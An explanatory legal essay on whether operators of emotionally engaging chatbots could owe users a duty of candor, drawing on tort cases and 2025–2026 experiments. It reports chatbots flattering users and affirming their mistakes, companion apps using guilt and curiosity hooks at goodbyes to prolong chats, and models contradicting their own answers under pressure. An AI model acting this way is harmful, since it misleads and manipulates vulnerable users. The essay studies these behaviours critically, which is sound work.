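# Could a legal duty of candor apply to emotionally engaging chatbots?

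## What a duty of candor is and why these chatbots raise the question

A duty of candor is a legal obligation to be truthful with someone. In its stronger forms, it includes volunteering important facts. Doctors owe a version of this duty to patients, and company directors owe one to shareholders, but a private seller of a used car owes very little of it to a buyer.

Emotionally engaging chatbots are AI systems that talk with people in a warm, personal way, and many users treat them as friends, partners or counselors. The law mostly treats the companies that run them as ordinary sellers, but that has begun to change. Bereaved families have sued some of these companies, and the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) counted sixteen American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 (*AI Chatbots*, 2026). Those laws, and several much older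 bodies of law, bear on whether anyone can require a company to make sure its chatbot tells users the truth.

### Dealing at arm's length

Most commerce happens at arm's length, meaning that each party looks after its own interests. The parties may not lie to each other, but they usually don't have to volunteer information. A Wisconsin land sale shows how this rule works and where its limits are. In 1974 Roy Ollerman paid $12,600 for a vacant lot in Brown Deer. When he excavated for a house, he hit a hidden well, which released water. He put the extra cost at more than $13,000 and alleged that the seller, an experienced developer, had known about the well and said nothing.

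The seller argued that it had no duty to speak, which was correct under the traditional rule. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc.* (1980), traced that rule to the individualism of the nineteenth century, when judges thought a diligent trader should be allowed to profit from knowing more than the other side. The court let Ollerman's claim go forward anyway. It noted that judges had already made exceptions when a seller hides a defect or tells a half-truth to mislead, when only one party can know the facts, and when the parties have a fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary is a person or firm legally bound to act for someone else's benefit because that person trusts and depends on them.

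The court also drew on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Section 551 requires a party to disclose "facts basic to the transaction" if it knows the other party is about to enter the deal under a mistake about them, and if the other party would reasonably expect to be told because of their relationship or the customs of the trade. A basic fact concerns the essence of the bargain, a narrower category than a material fact, which is any fact likely to matter to a reasonable person's decision. The *Restatement* adds that courts had generally applied the clause where one side's conduct came close to swindling.

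Section 551 is a promising rule for chatbots because the company knows how it trained and tuned the product, and users have no way to find out. But the rule applies when someone enters a transaction, and a companion chatbot's worst answers may come months after the user signed up, in a conversation that involves no purchase.

### How much truth: lying, answering, volunteering

Legal duties of truthfulness have three levels. The lowest is a ban on lying, which binds everyone in commerce. The second is a duty to answer questions correctly and completely. The most demanding is a duty to disclose material facts without being asked.

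Half-truths fall between the ban on lying and the duty to answer completely. *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025) explains that the common law imposes no freestanding duty to disclose, but a person who chooses to speak must add whatever the listener needs in order not to be misled. How far this duty extends depends on what counts as speaking. Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, did not discuss a coming United Nations cap on sulfur in ship fuel in its public offering documents. Its share price fell 41% when it later announced a drop in storage contracts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors could not sue over the silence alone under the securities rule they had invoked, because they needed a statement that the omission made misleading.

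Azmat thinks this approach is too mechanical and would ask what a speaker is using a statement to do, including whether the speaker means to conceal something. The disagreement is about securities filings, but it would matter a good deal for companion chatbots. "I'm always here for you" asserts hardly anything that can be checked, yet it may give a user a firm and mistaken idea of what she is talking to.

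According to the legal treatise chapter *Negligent Nondisclosure*, a defendant who has a duty to speak can also be liable for negligence, either in gathering the information needed to speak accurately or in leaving out some facts while disclosing others. Whether a duty to speak exists depends largely on the relationship between the parties.

Fiduciaries are distinguished by their duty to volunteer information. Company directors who ask shareholders to vote on a merger, for example, must disclose everything material. *Duty of Candor* (2025), on the open casebook platform H2O, defines this as whatever a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider important in deciding how to vote. It places the requirement under the duty of loyalty, which forbids fiduciaries to put their own interests ahead of those of the person they serve. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the standard its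 best-known wording in 1928: "Not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive." Daniel Solove, a law professor who quotes the line on the site of his company TeachPrivacy, argues that the law should hold technology companies to such a standard, especially when people use AI for health care or therapy.

### Honesty, accuracy and loyalty

The word "truthful" conflates three things that a speaker can get wrong separately. Honesty means saying what one believes. Accuracy means being right. Loyalty concerns whose interest the speaker serves. A doctor can honestly give a patient the wrong diagnosis, and a broker can state only accurate facts while choosing them to earn a commission.

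Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already separates honesty from accuracy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin set out three kinds of misrepresentation:

- Deceit requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, or did not care, and meant to deceive.
- Negligence requires only a failure to take ordinary care in finding out the facts or stating them, provided that the speaker owed a duty of care.
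- Strict responsibility, which not every state recognizes, ignores good faith altogether. It applies to a speaker who has an economic interest in the transaction and who spoke from personal knowledge or ought necessarily to have known the truth. The listener is then justified in "expecting infallibility".

All three require a false statement of fact, and a listener who relied on it and suffered damage.

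Deceit is the hard one to apply to a language model, the kind of system underneath these chatbots. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes such a model as generating a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), based on vast amounts of human writing. JCOTS adds that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message. When a companion chatbot writes "I missed you today", it is unclear what belief the sentence could misreport. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether models have anything like beliefs, and a court is unlikely to want to settle that question to decide a consumer's claim.

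Any duty of candor would fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, because a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot be sued. Clare Huntington, a family-law scholar at Columbia, says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot when "they're actually in a relationship with a tech company." A company's employees have beliefs and intentions, and there are records of both. If employees wrote a profile describing a chatbot character as a licensed psychologist, someone at the company knew the description was false. But if the model makes up a safe dose of a drug, probably nobody at the company chose or even foresaw that statement.

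Operators can also cite Teo and colleagues, who point out that human-likeness often arises without deliberate design, because the system works through human language, and that developers may be unable to control it fully. This is a fair answer to a charge of deceit but a weaker one to a charge of negligence, which concerns how much care the company took with a product it knew to be unpredictable. The answer is weaker still if the company trained the persona on purpose, and JCOTS reports that developers across the industry now put effort into doing so.

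### The chatbots and the people who use them

A companion chatbot, such as Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, is an AI system built to keep up a human-like, emotionally engaging relationship over many conversations. Teo and colleagues observe that seeming human is part of what such a product promises, and so part of the business. They also note that many users report relief from loneliness. A therapy-adjacent chatbot is one that people use, or that a company presents, as a source of mental health support although it is not a licensed service. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built for many kinds of tasks, but people also talk to them about their troubles.

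*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT. Character.AI was among the least used brands in the survey. Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, based on the same survey, shows that 20% of all adults had used chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, the 10% is roughly one in five users. Among all adults under 30, one in five had sought emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Almost one in five adolescents reported using chatbots for mental health advice in research that Gotkine (2026) covered in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*.

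British figures are higher. The government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Of all participants, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The institute counted companionship, emotional support and social interaction together, which probably explains much of the gap with Pew's 10%.

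Which products people use matters more for the law than the totals in these surveys. JCOTS reports that only 5% of the British respondents who sought emotional support from AI used a chatbot marketed for companionship, and the rest relied overwhelmingly on general assistants. It concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people use as companions. However, JCOTS also cites a study that gives some support to the distinction. In simulated adolescent emergencies, general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion products only 22.2%. Still, a duty that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of the conversations that prompt the concern.

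Who relies on chatbots, and how much they trust them, also matters. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 British adults for *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) and found that 67% trusted language models for information about health and 38% for advice on personal relationships. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all Americans who consult chatbots about health find the answers helpful. But that is the users' own judgment, and a patient who gets a confident wrong answer would find it hard to tell that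 it was wrong.

### One user and her four questions

Imagine a woman who lives alone, feels lonely and takes an antidepressant. She has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for several months. At different times she asks it:

1. "Are you a licensed therapist?"
2. "Can I stop my medication?"
3. "Everyone says my plan is reckless, but you agree with me, don't you?"
4. "Why do you want me to stay?"

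Her question about the license concerns credentials and is the easy one, because the true answer is no for every user and the operator knows it. Even the ban on lying covers a false "yes", so the remaining difficulties are the practical ones of whether the law treats the chatbot's answer as the company's statement and whether she can show that relying on it harmed her.

Whether she can stop her medication is a question of medical fact, and the answer depends on her drug, dose and history. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, so prescribers usually reduce the dose in steps. A bare "yes, if you feel ready" would be dangerous even if the speaker sincerely believed it. She needs an accurate and complete answer, including advice to speak to whoever prescribed the drug.

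When she asks about her plan, she is looking for agreement. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, and experiments have measured both the tendency and the errors that come with it. The law of misrepresentation is hard to apply here because it covers statements of fact, and "I agree with you" is on its face an opinion. A human friend who said it insincerely would be misreporting her own mind, but a model may have no opinion to misreport. The harm lies in what the reply leaves out about the plan's risks.

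A user who asks a chatbot "Why do you want me to stay?" is making a mistake, because the company has the commercial reason to keep her talking, whatever goes on inside the model. Columbia University describes a 2025 study by the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas in which more than a third of 1,200 chatbot sign-off messages contained emotionally manipulative tactics, such as "I exist solely for you". Users who saw such messages stayed longer and disclosed more. A complete answer to her question would mention how the company makes money. An arm's-length seller doesn't have to volunteer that, and most sellers' customers already know it. But a fiduciary with a conflict of interest would have had to tell her before she asked.

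### The legal routes

Under negligence law, an operator would have to take reasonable care over what its chatbot tells people, if it owed them a duty of care. Professional regulation includes the duties of disclosure that doctors and therapists owe their patients, as well as licensing laws that forbid unlicensed people from presenting themselves as licensed professionals ("holding out"), even if no harm results. Fiduciary law would require the operator to put the user's interests first, as it already requires of investment advisers who deliver their advice through software, and a North Carolina bill would impose a statutory duty of loyalty on chatbot companies. Consumer protection law prohibits deceptive practices, meaning representations or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. The new state chatbot laws require specific disclosures, most often that the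 user is talking to a machine. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech and may limit how much accuracy any of these laws can compel.

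## Experiments on warmth, flattery and accuracy

A duty of candor would matter most if the qualities that make a chatbot pleasant to talk to also made it less truthful. Experiments since 2025 give good evidence that flattery changes how people judge their own conduct. The evidence that warmth causes factual errors is weaker, because a later study found much of the same drop in accuracy in models that had not been made warmer.

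### Retraining models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, ranging from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions, which asked for the voice of someone's "closest and most supportive friend". The researchers then fine-tuned the five models, continuing their training on this small, specialized set of rewritten replies.

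The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers: 500 on general trivia, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 on conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong. On average, the warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, so 7.4 is the safer figure to cite.

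The gap grew when the user sounded sad. The team gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, her relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. With a sad user, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. False beliefs also widened the gap. When the user added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Overall, they were about 40% more likely to affirm the user's mistake. In a medical example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, most models will confirm that the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks is a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response". The woman who hopes to hear that she can stop her antidepressant is in a similar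 position, since she is sad and has an answer in mind.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers had to show that warmth caused the extra errors. Their warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below.

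### Whether warmth is the cause

A cold, concise style may happen to suit short factual questions, and so hide damage that the retraining itself does. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They retrained three small models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone, and the models still got worse.

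| Correct answers | Original | Retrained, tone unchanged | Retrained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical exam | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen, medical exam | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek, medical exam | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama, trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen, trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek, trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Warmth changed scores on the medical questions by at most one point. On trivia, it lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by another four points, but the warm DeepSeek model scored nine points higher than the one with its tone unchanged. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

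This doesn't refute the earlier experiment. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models were smaller. Theirs had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the cold-style control included GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion. Small models may be easier to damage. Neither team retrained a current flagship model, so the size of the effect in today's products is unknown. But whichever explanation is right, an operator that fine-tunes a model to give it a personality and doesn't recheck its accuracy may be offering a less accurate product.

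The cause of the errors matters more for the remedy, because if warmth itself produced them, a duty of accuracy would push companies toward colder chatbots. Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth need not produce errors. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in the tests, and the warm models trained on it stayed within two points of the originals on medical questions and common misconceptions.

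However, the same models did worse on MASK, an honesty test that records a model's answer and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. After the warm training, Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. Qwen's fell from 31% to 22%, but with only 125 questions that could be chance. So the warm models could still produce the right answer, but at least two of them became more likely to contradict it under pressure. When the researchers varied the tone by subject, reserving warmth for emotional support, the scores were higher than with uniform warmth, though only Qwen's rose above its original level.

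MASK offers courts a workable definition of dishonesty in a machine. A court could compare the answer a chatbot gives when nothing is at stake with the one it gives when the user wants to hear something else, without having to decide whether the chatbot has beliefs.

Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six models they tested this way, but honesty scores rose in all six. The original Llama model's medical accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes pointed the user to crisis services instead of answering. Sycophancy was the hardest problem to reduce. Even with the best of the team's written instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time.

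### Flattering advice

Many questions people ask a companion have no known correct answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people ask whether they behaved well. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community votes on who was at fault. The community had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

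Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either approve or disapprove of what the participant did. On a seven-point scale, participants who received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

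These figures probably overstate the effect an honest chatbot would have, since the study compared approving replies with disapproving ones. It had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

In the two other experiments, participants read a single reply to an imaginary dispute. The reply's approval affected their judgment, but neither a warm, human-like tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference. This is a problem for any rule that regulates a chatbot's manner or requires it to identify itself.

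Warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict, with different banners displayed. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot may validate users even when they are wrong lowered their trust slightly, but they remained just as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. If this holds outside the experiment, users would still act on a chatbot's flattery even if the operator fully disclosed it.

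In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy on average where a question had a correct answer. It also brought their choices closer together, though making the model more sycophantic weakened that effect. Flattering advice can thus be better than no advice but worse than candid advice. A plaintiff would therefore want the court to compare the chatbot's advice with a candid chatbot's, while the operator would prefer a comparison with no advice at all.

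Whether competition will fix this is also disputed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a chatbot with an objective persona 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot, although they trusted it less than the unmodified version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most participants chose sycophantic AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little sign that users' choices push companies toward more harmful flattery, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found too sycophantic. These findings suggest that candor loses a company some goodwill, but nobody has yet measured the effect on its business.

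### Guilt and curiosity at the goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) bears on the question "Why do you want me to stay?" It tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the replies of Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation. The overall share was 31% across all six apps and 37%, the study's headline figure, without Flourish.

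De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish suggests that a company's aims shape what its chatbot does. That is plausible, but one app is weak evidence, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. An audit like this shows what a product does, but a court would need internal documents to establish that someone at the company wanted it to do that.

Farewells designed to prolong a chat did so in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a plain farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. "I exist solely for you, remember?" produced an average of 0.93 messages. Participants' ratings suggested that they stayed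 out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

When 1,137 people judged the same messages, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app and to hold the company liable. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic, was no worse than a plain goodbye on these measures, so a regulator that waits for complaints would miss it. According to a later summary from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, people who perceive a manipulative intent are less susceptible to the hook. This gives some reason to think that an honest account of the company's motive would help users leave, even though warnings about flattery did little. None of the experiments tested such an account.

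### What users gain

De Freitas and colleagues also report that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. In their earlier research on this, people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is a short time for a companion relationship. Repeated use may have a drawback. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants ended the study nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

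The evidence so far suggests that a duty of candor would not destroy the comfort users value, though operators might argue otherwise. In the warning-label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who did not. One companion, Flourish, also lets people leave without a guilt trip.

### Measuring candor in a chatbot

An investigator can test whether a chatbot claims to hold a license simply by asking it, as Pennsylvania did with Character.AI. For medical questions, the experiments provide two better measures: how often the chatbot is wrong with and without emotional cues, and how often it endorses a false belief.

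Suppose an operator fine-tunes a general model into a companion chatbot. A regulator asks both versions the same 500 questions about medicines, first plainly and then with a remark that the user feels sad. In a third round, each question includes a false belief, such as that it is safe to stop taking a drug abruptly. These figures are invented but close in size to the effects in the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

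| Test | Original model | Companion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, plain question | 50 (10%) | 85 (17%) | 7 points |
| Wrong answers, sad user | 55 (11%) | 115 (23%) | 12 points |
| Replies endorsing the false belief | 75 (15%) | 105 (21%) | 6 points |

The companion is 7 points less accurate on plain questions and 12 points less accurate with a sad user, so sadness adds 5 points to the cost of the persona. Chance could explain some of this. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 4 points either way, so the difference is probably real. The 5-point effect of sadness combines four error rates, and its margin is about 6 points, so this test could not establish it. With 2,000 questions the margin would shrink to about 3. (These margins treat all the answers as independent. Comparing the versions question by question would usually narrow them.)

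An outsider can run only part of this test. Anyone can ask the public companion the plain and the sad questions, but only the operator is sure to have the model from before the fine-tuning. A court or regulator would have to order access to it. That access would be worth ordering in a negligence case, because the original model shows how accurate the company's product already was when the company chose to change it.

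To test how a chatbot responds to "you agree with me, don't you?", a tester can describe the same dispute from each side in separate conversations. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases on a benchmark named ELEPHANT. The tester can see that such a chatbot's agreement is worth little without deciding who was right. The tester could also present the woman's plan twice, once as something she wants to do and once as something she wants to be talked out of.

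The choice of test will affect which models pass. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment that put ten models under growing pressure from users in medical conversations. The experiment ranked the models differently from an earlier sycophancy test. A rule against "sycophancy" would therefore have to specify a test, because otherwise each operator could cite the one on which it does best.

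## Air Canada's chatbot and the proposed general duty to tell the truth

Accuracy tests help a user in court only if the law holds the operator liable for its chatbot's errors. The best-known ruling to hold an operator liable concerned an Air Canada ticket. The customer had no attachment to the chatbot, so the case helps show how much accuracy the law expects of a company when trust and loneliness are not factors.

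### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. A company representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

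Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes loss. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

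The claim had five elements, and Moffatt succeeded on each:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not say why customers should check one part of its website against another.
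4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no way to know which part of the site was right.
5. **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The tribunal awarded $650.88, which it calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract but never produced them.

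The ruling carries little weight as precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes. The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the ruling. Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little to consider beyond the wrong answer and the airline's poor excuses for it. The operator of a language model would present test results and argue that even a carefully built model makes mistakes. It would also point to its disclaimers, which did not feature in Moffatt's case.

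Both arguments helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia trial court. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts. It also declined to hold that releasing a model that sometimes errs is negligent in itself. But the journalist checked the story and never believed it, whereas a woman who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may well believe what it tells her, as the company has encouraged her to do.

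### The American rules

Moffatt might have had a harder time in the United States, where the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has separate rules for financial and physical harm. Section 552 covers financial loss caused by someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". That wording fits an investor misled by an auditor's report better than it fits Moffatt, who was flying to a grandparent's funeral.

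Section 311, which has no such restriction, makes a person who negligently gives false information liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably acts on it. A Mr. King claimed that a negligent misrepresentation by a business called Auto Max had put him at risk of injury. Both sides argued the case under section 552, the financial standard, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania applied section 311 instead.

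The Supreme Court of California explained how section 311 works in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), which is unrelated to the later Garcia case against Character.AI's developer. Grace Morales had left Napoleon Johnson, a convicted murderer on parole, who then threatened to kill her. Her children's complaint alleged that his parole officer knew of the threats but told her, "He's not going to come looking for you." Johnson later kidnapped and shot her.

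The court held that the officer had no duty to volunteer information about Johnson, but that "the absence of a duty to speak does not entitle one to speak falsely." Once the officer chose to discuss the danger, he had to take reasonable care. The *Restatement* extends this duty to anyone who gives information in the course of an activity that furthers their own interests, if they know or should realize that someone's safety may depend on its accuracy. The duty can apply even if the information is free.

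An operator whose companion chatbot answers "Can I stop my medication?" seems to meet that description. It earns or hopes to earn money from the conversation, and it almost certainly knows that people ask chatbots for medical advice. The user's difficulty would be proving reliance. Morales's children had not alleged that she believed the officer, and her evident fear of Johnson suggested that she did not, so the court required them to amend their complaint. Similarly, a user who had already decided to stop her drug and only wanted approval might not be able to show that the chatbot's answer changed anything, and the saved conversation would be the best evidence for either her or the company.

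Section 310, a neighboring rule for deliberate misrepresentation, could make it less necessary to decide what a chatbot believes. As quoted in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, it applies to a speaker who knows that a statement is false or who knows "that he has not the knowledge which he professes". The speaker must at least have reason to realize that the statement will probably lead someone to take an unreasonable physical risk. Suppose a company knows that its companion chatbot gives unreliable medical advice and still lets it answer as confidently as a doctor would. If a court treats the chatbot's words as the company's, nobody needs to have known that the particular answer was wrong.

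It is harder to hold a party liable for silence, even under section 551, the rule in the Wisconsin land sale. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, the Massachusetts court found no liability for a seller that had not mentioned termites, saying that the law could not provide special rules for them. But section 551 does require a party to correct its own half-truths.

If a companion chatbot answers "Why do you want me to stay?" with "Because I love talking to you", it arguably gives a partial explanation that omits the company's reason. Renewing a monthly subscription could count as the transaction that section 551 requires. Even then, the user would probably recover little more than the subscription fee.

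### The mushroom guide

The strongest American precedent for operators involves a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on it to judge which mushrooms were safe, then picked and ate death caps on a New Year's outing in Marin County, California. Both needed liver transplants, and the Los Angeles Times' *Second Victim of Mushroom Poisoning Gets a New Liver* reported that they were believed to be the second and third people in the United States to receive one for mushroom poisoning. They sued the book's American publisher.

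The plaintiffs lost *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the strict liability that applies to defective tires and insecticides did not apply. It also held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The publisher did not have to print a warning either, because it could not know what to warn about without investigating. The court cited the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" as a further reason. The principle was still in use in 2024, when a Los Angeles judge rejected the idea of a duty to verify every book (Daily Journal, *Judge: publishers have no duty to investigate accuracy of books*).

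Like Putnam, the operator of a companion chatbot would find it burdensome to check everything it supplies. The burden would be even heavier than checking every page of a book, because the chatbot will discuss almost anything. But Putnam bought finished copies of the guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. A companion's operator typically chooses the model, writes instructions for the character and may retrain the model to give it a personality. It can also correct the product after a complaint. This makes it more like an author than a distributor, although a company that only puts its name on somebody else's chatbot would have a stronger argument for being treated like Putnam. The user's situation also differs from a reader's, since she describes her own drug and mood and receives an answer composed for her.

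The court left open two routes to liability. It accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because they are technical tools, like a compass, and suggested that software might be one too if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". It also said that a publisher may take on a duty to check, and gave the example of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which a California court had held liable for a defective product that carried its seal of approval. An operator that advertises its companion chatbot as clinically tested would be in a similar position.

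A companion chatbot may therefore be closer to Air Canada's chatbot or to the mushroom guide, depending on the question. "Are you a licensed therapist?" and "Why do you want me to stay?" concern the operator's own product and business, just as the refund policy concerned Air Canada's. The operator has the facts and can easily check them. The medication question is about a similar subject to the mushroom guide, but the answer is specific to the user and the operator helped to shape it, so section 311 seems the better fit. "You agree with me, don't you?" falls outside both cases unless the reply also states something false about the plan.

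### "Careless speech"

All these claims depend on a user who suffered harm and can trace it to an answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, ask whether the law could require truthfulness earlier, when companies design their models. They are mainly concerned with small errors that only an expert would notice. For example, ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for one of the three researchers. Each error may do little damage, but they argue that millions of them gradually degrade what a society knows.

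They call this "careless speech" and define it by two conditions. First, the model answers a prompt that calls for facts, in a way that an average user would reasonably take as true. Second, the answer has at least one of these defects: false or invented facts, one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, or missing or inaccurate references.

This definition covers more than negligent misrepresentation does. A prompt can call for facts indirectly, as in the proposal's example of a request for the best way to cook a steak. If the woman asks a companion to agree with a plan to spend her savings, an encouraging reply that leaves out the obvious risks could count as careless because it is incomplete, even without proof that she acted on it.

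Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law and human rights law for existing duties that could cover such speech. They found several, but none covered it fully.

| Area | Existing duty | Why it misses most chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | To provide accurate and reliable information | Model providers are not clearly journalists |
| Advertising | Not to mislead consumers about goods | It covers sales claims, not a general chatbot's replies |
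| Research | To report findings honestly | The main international standard is non-binding and covers higher education |
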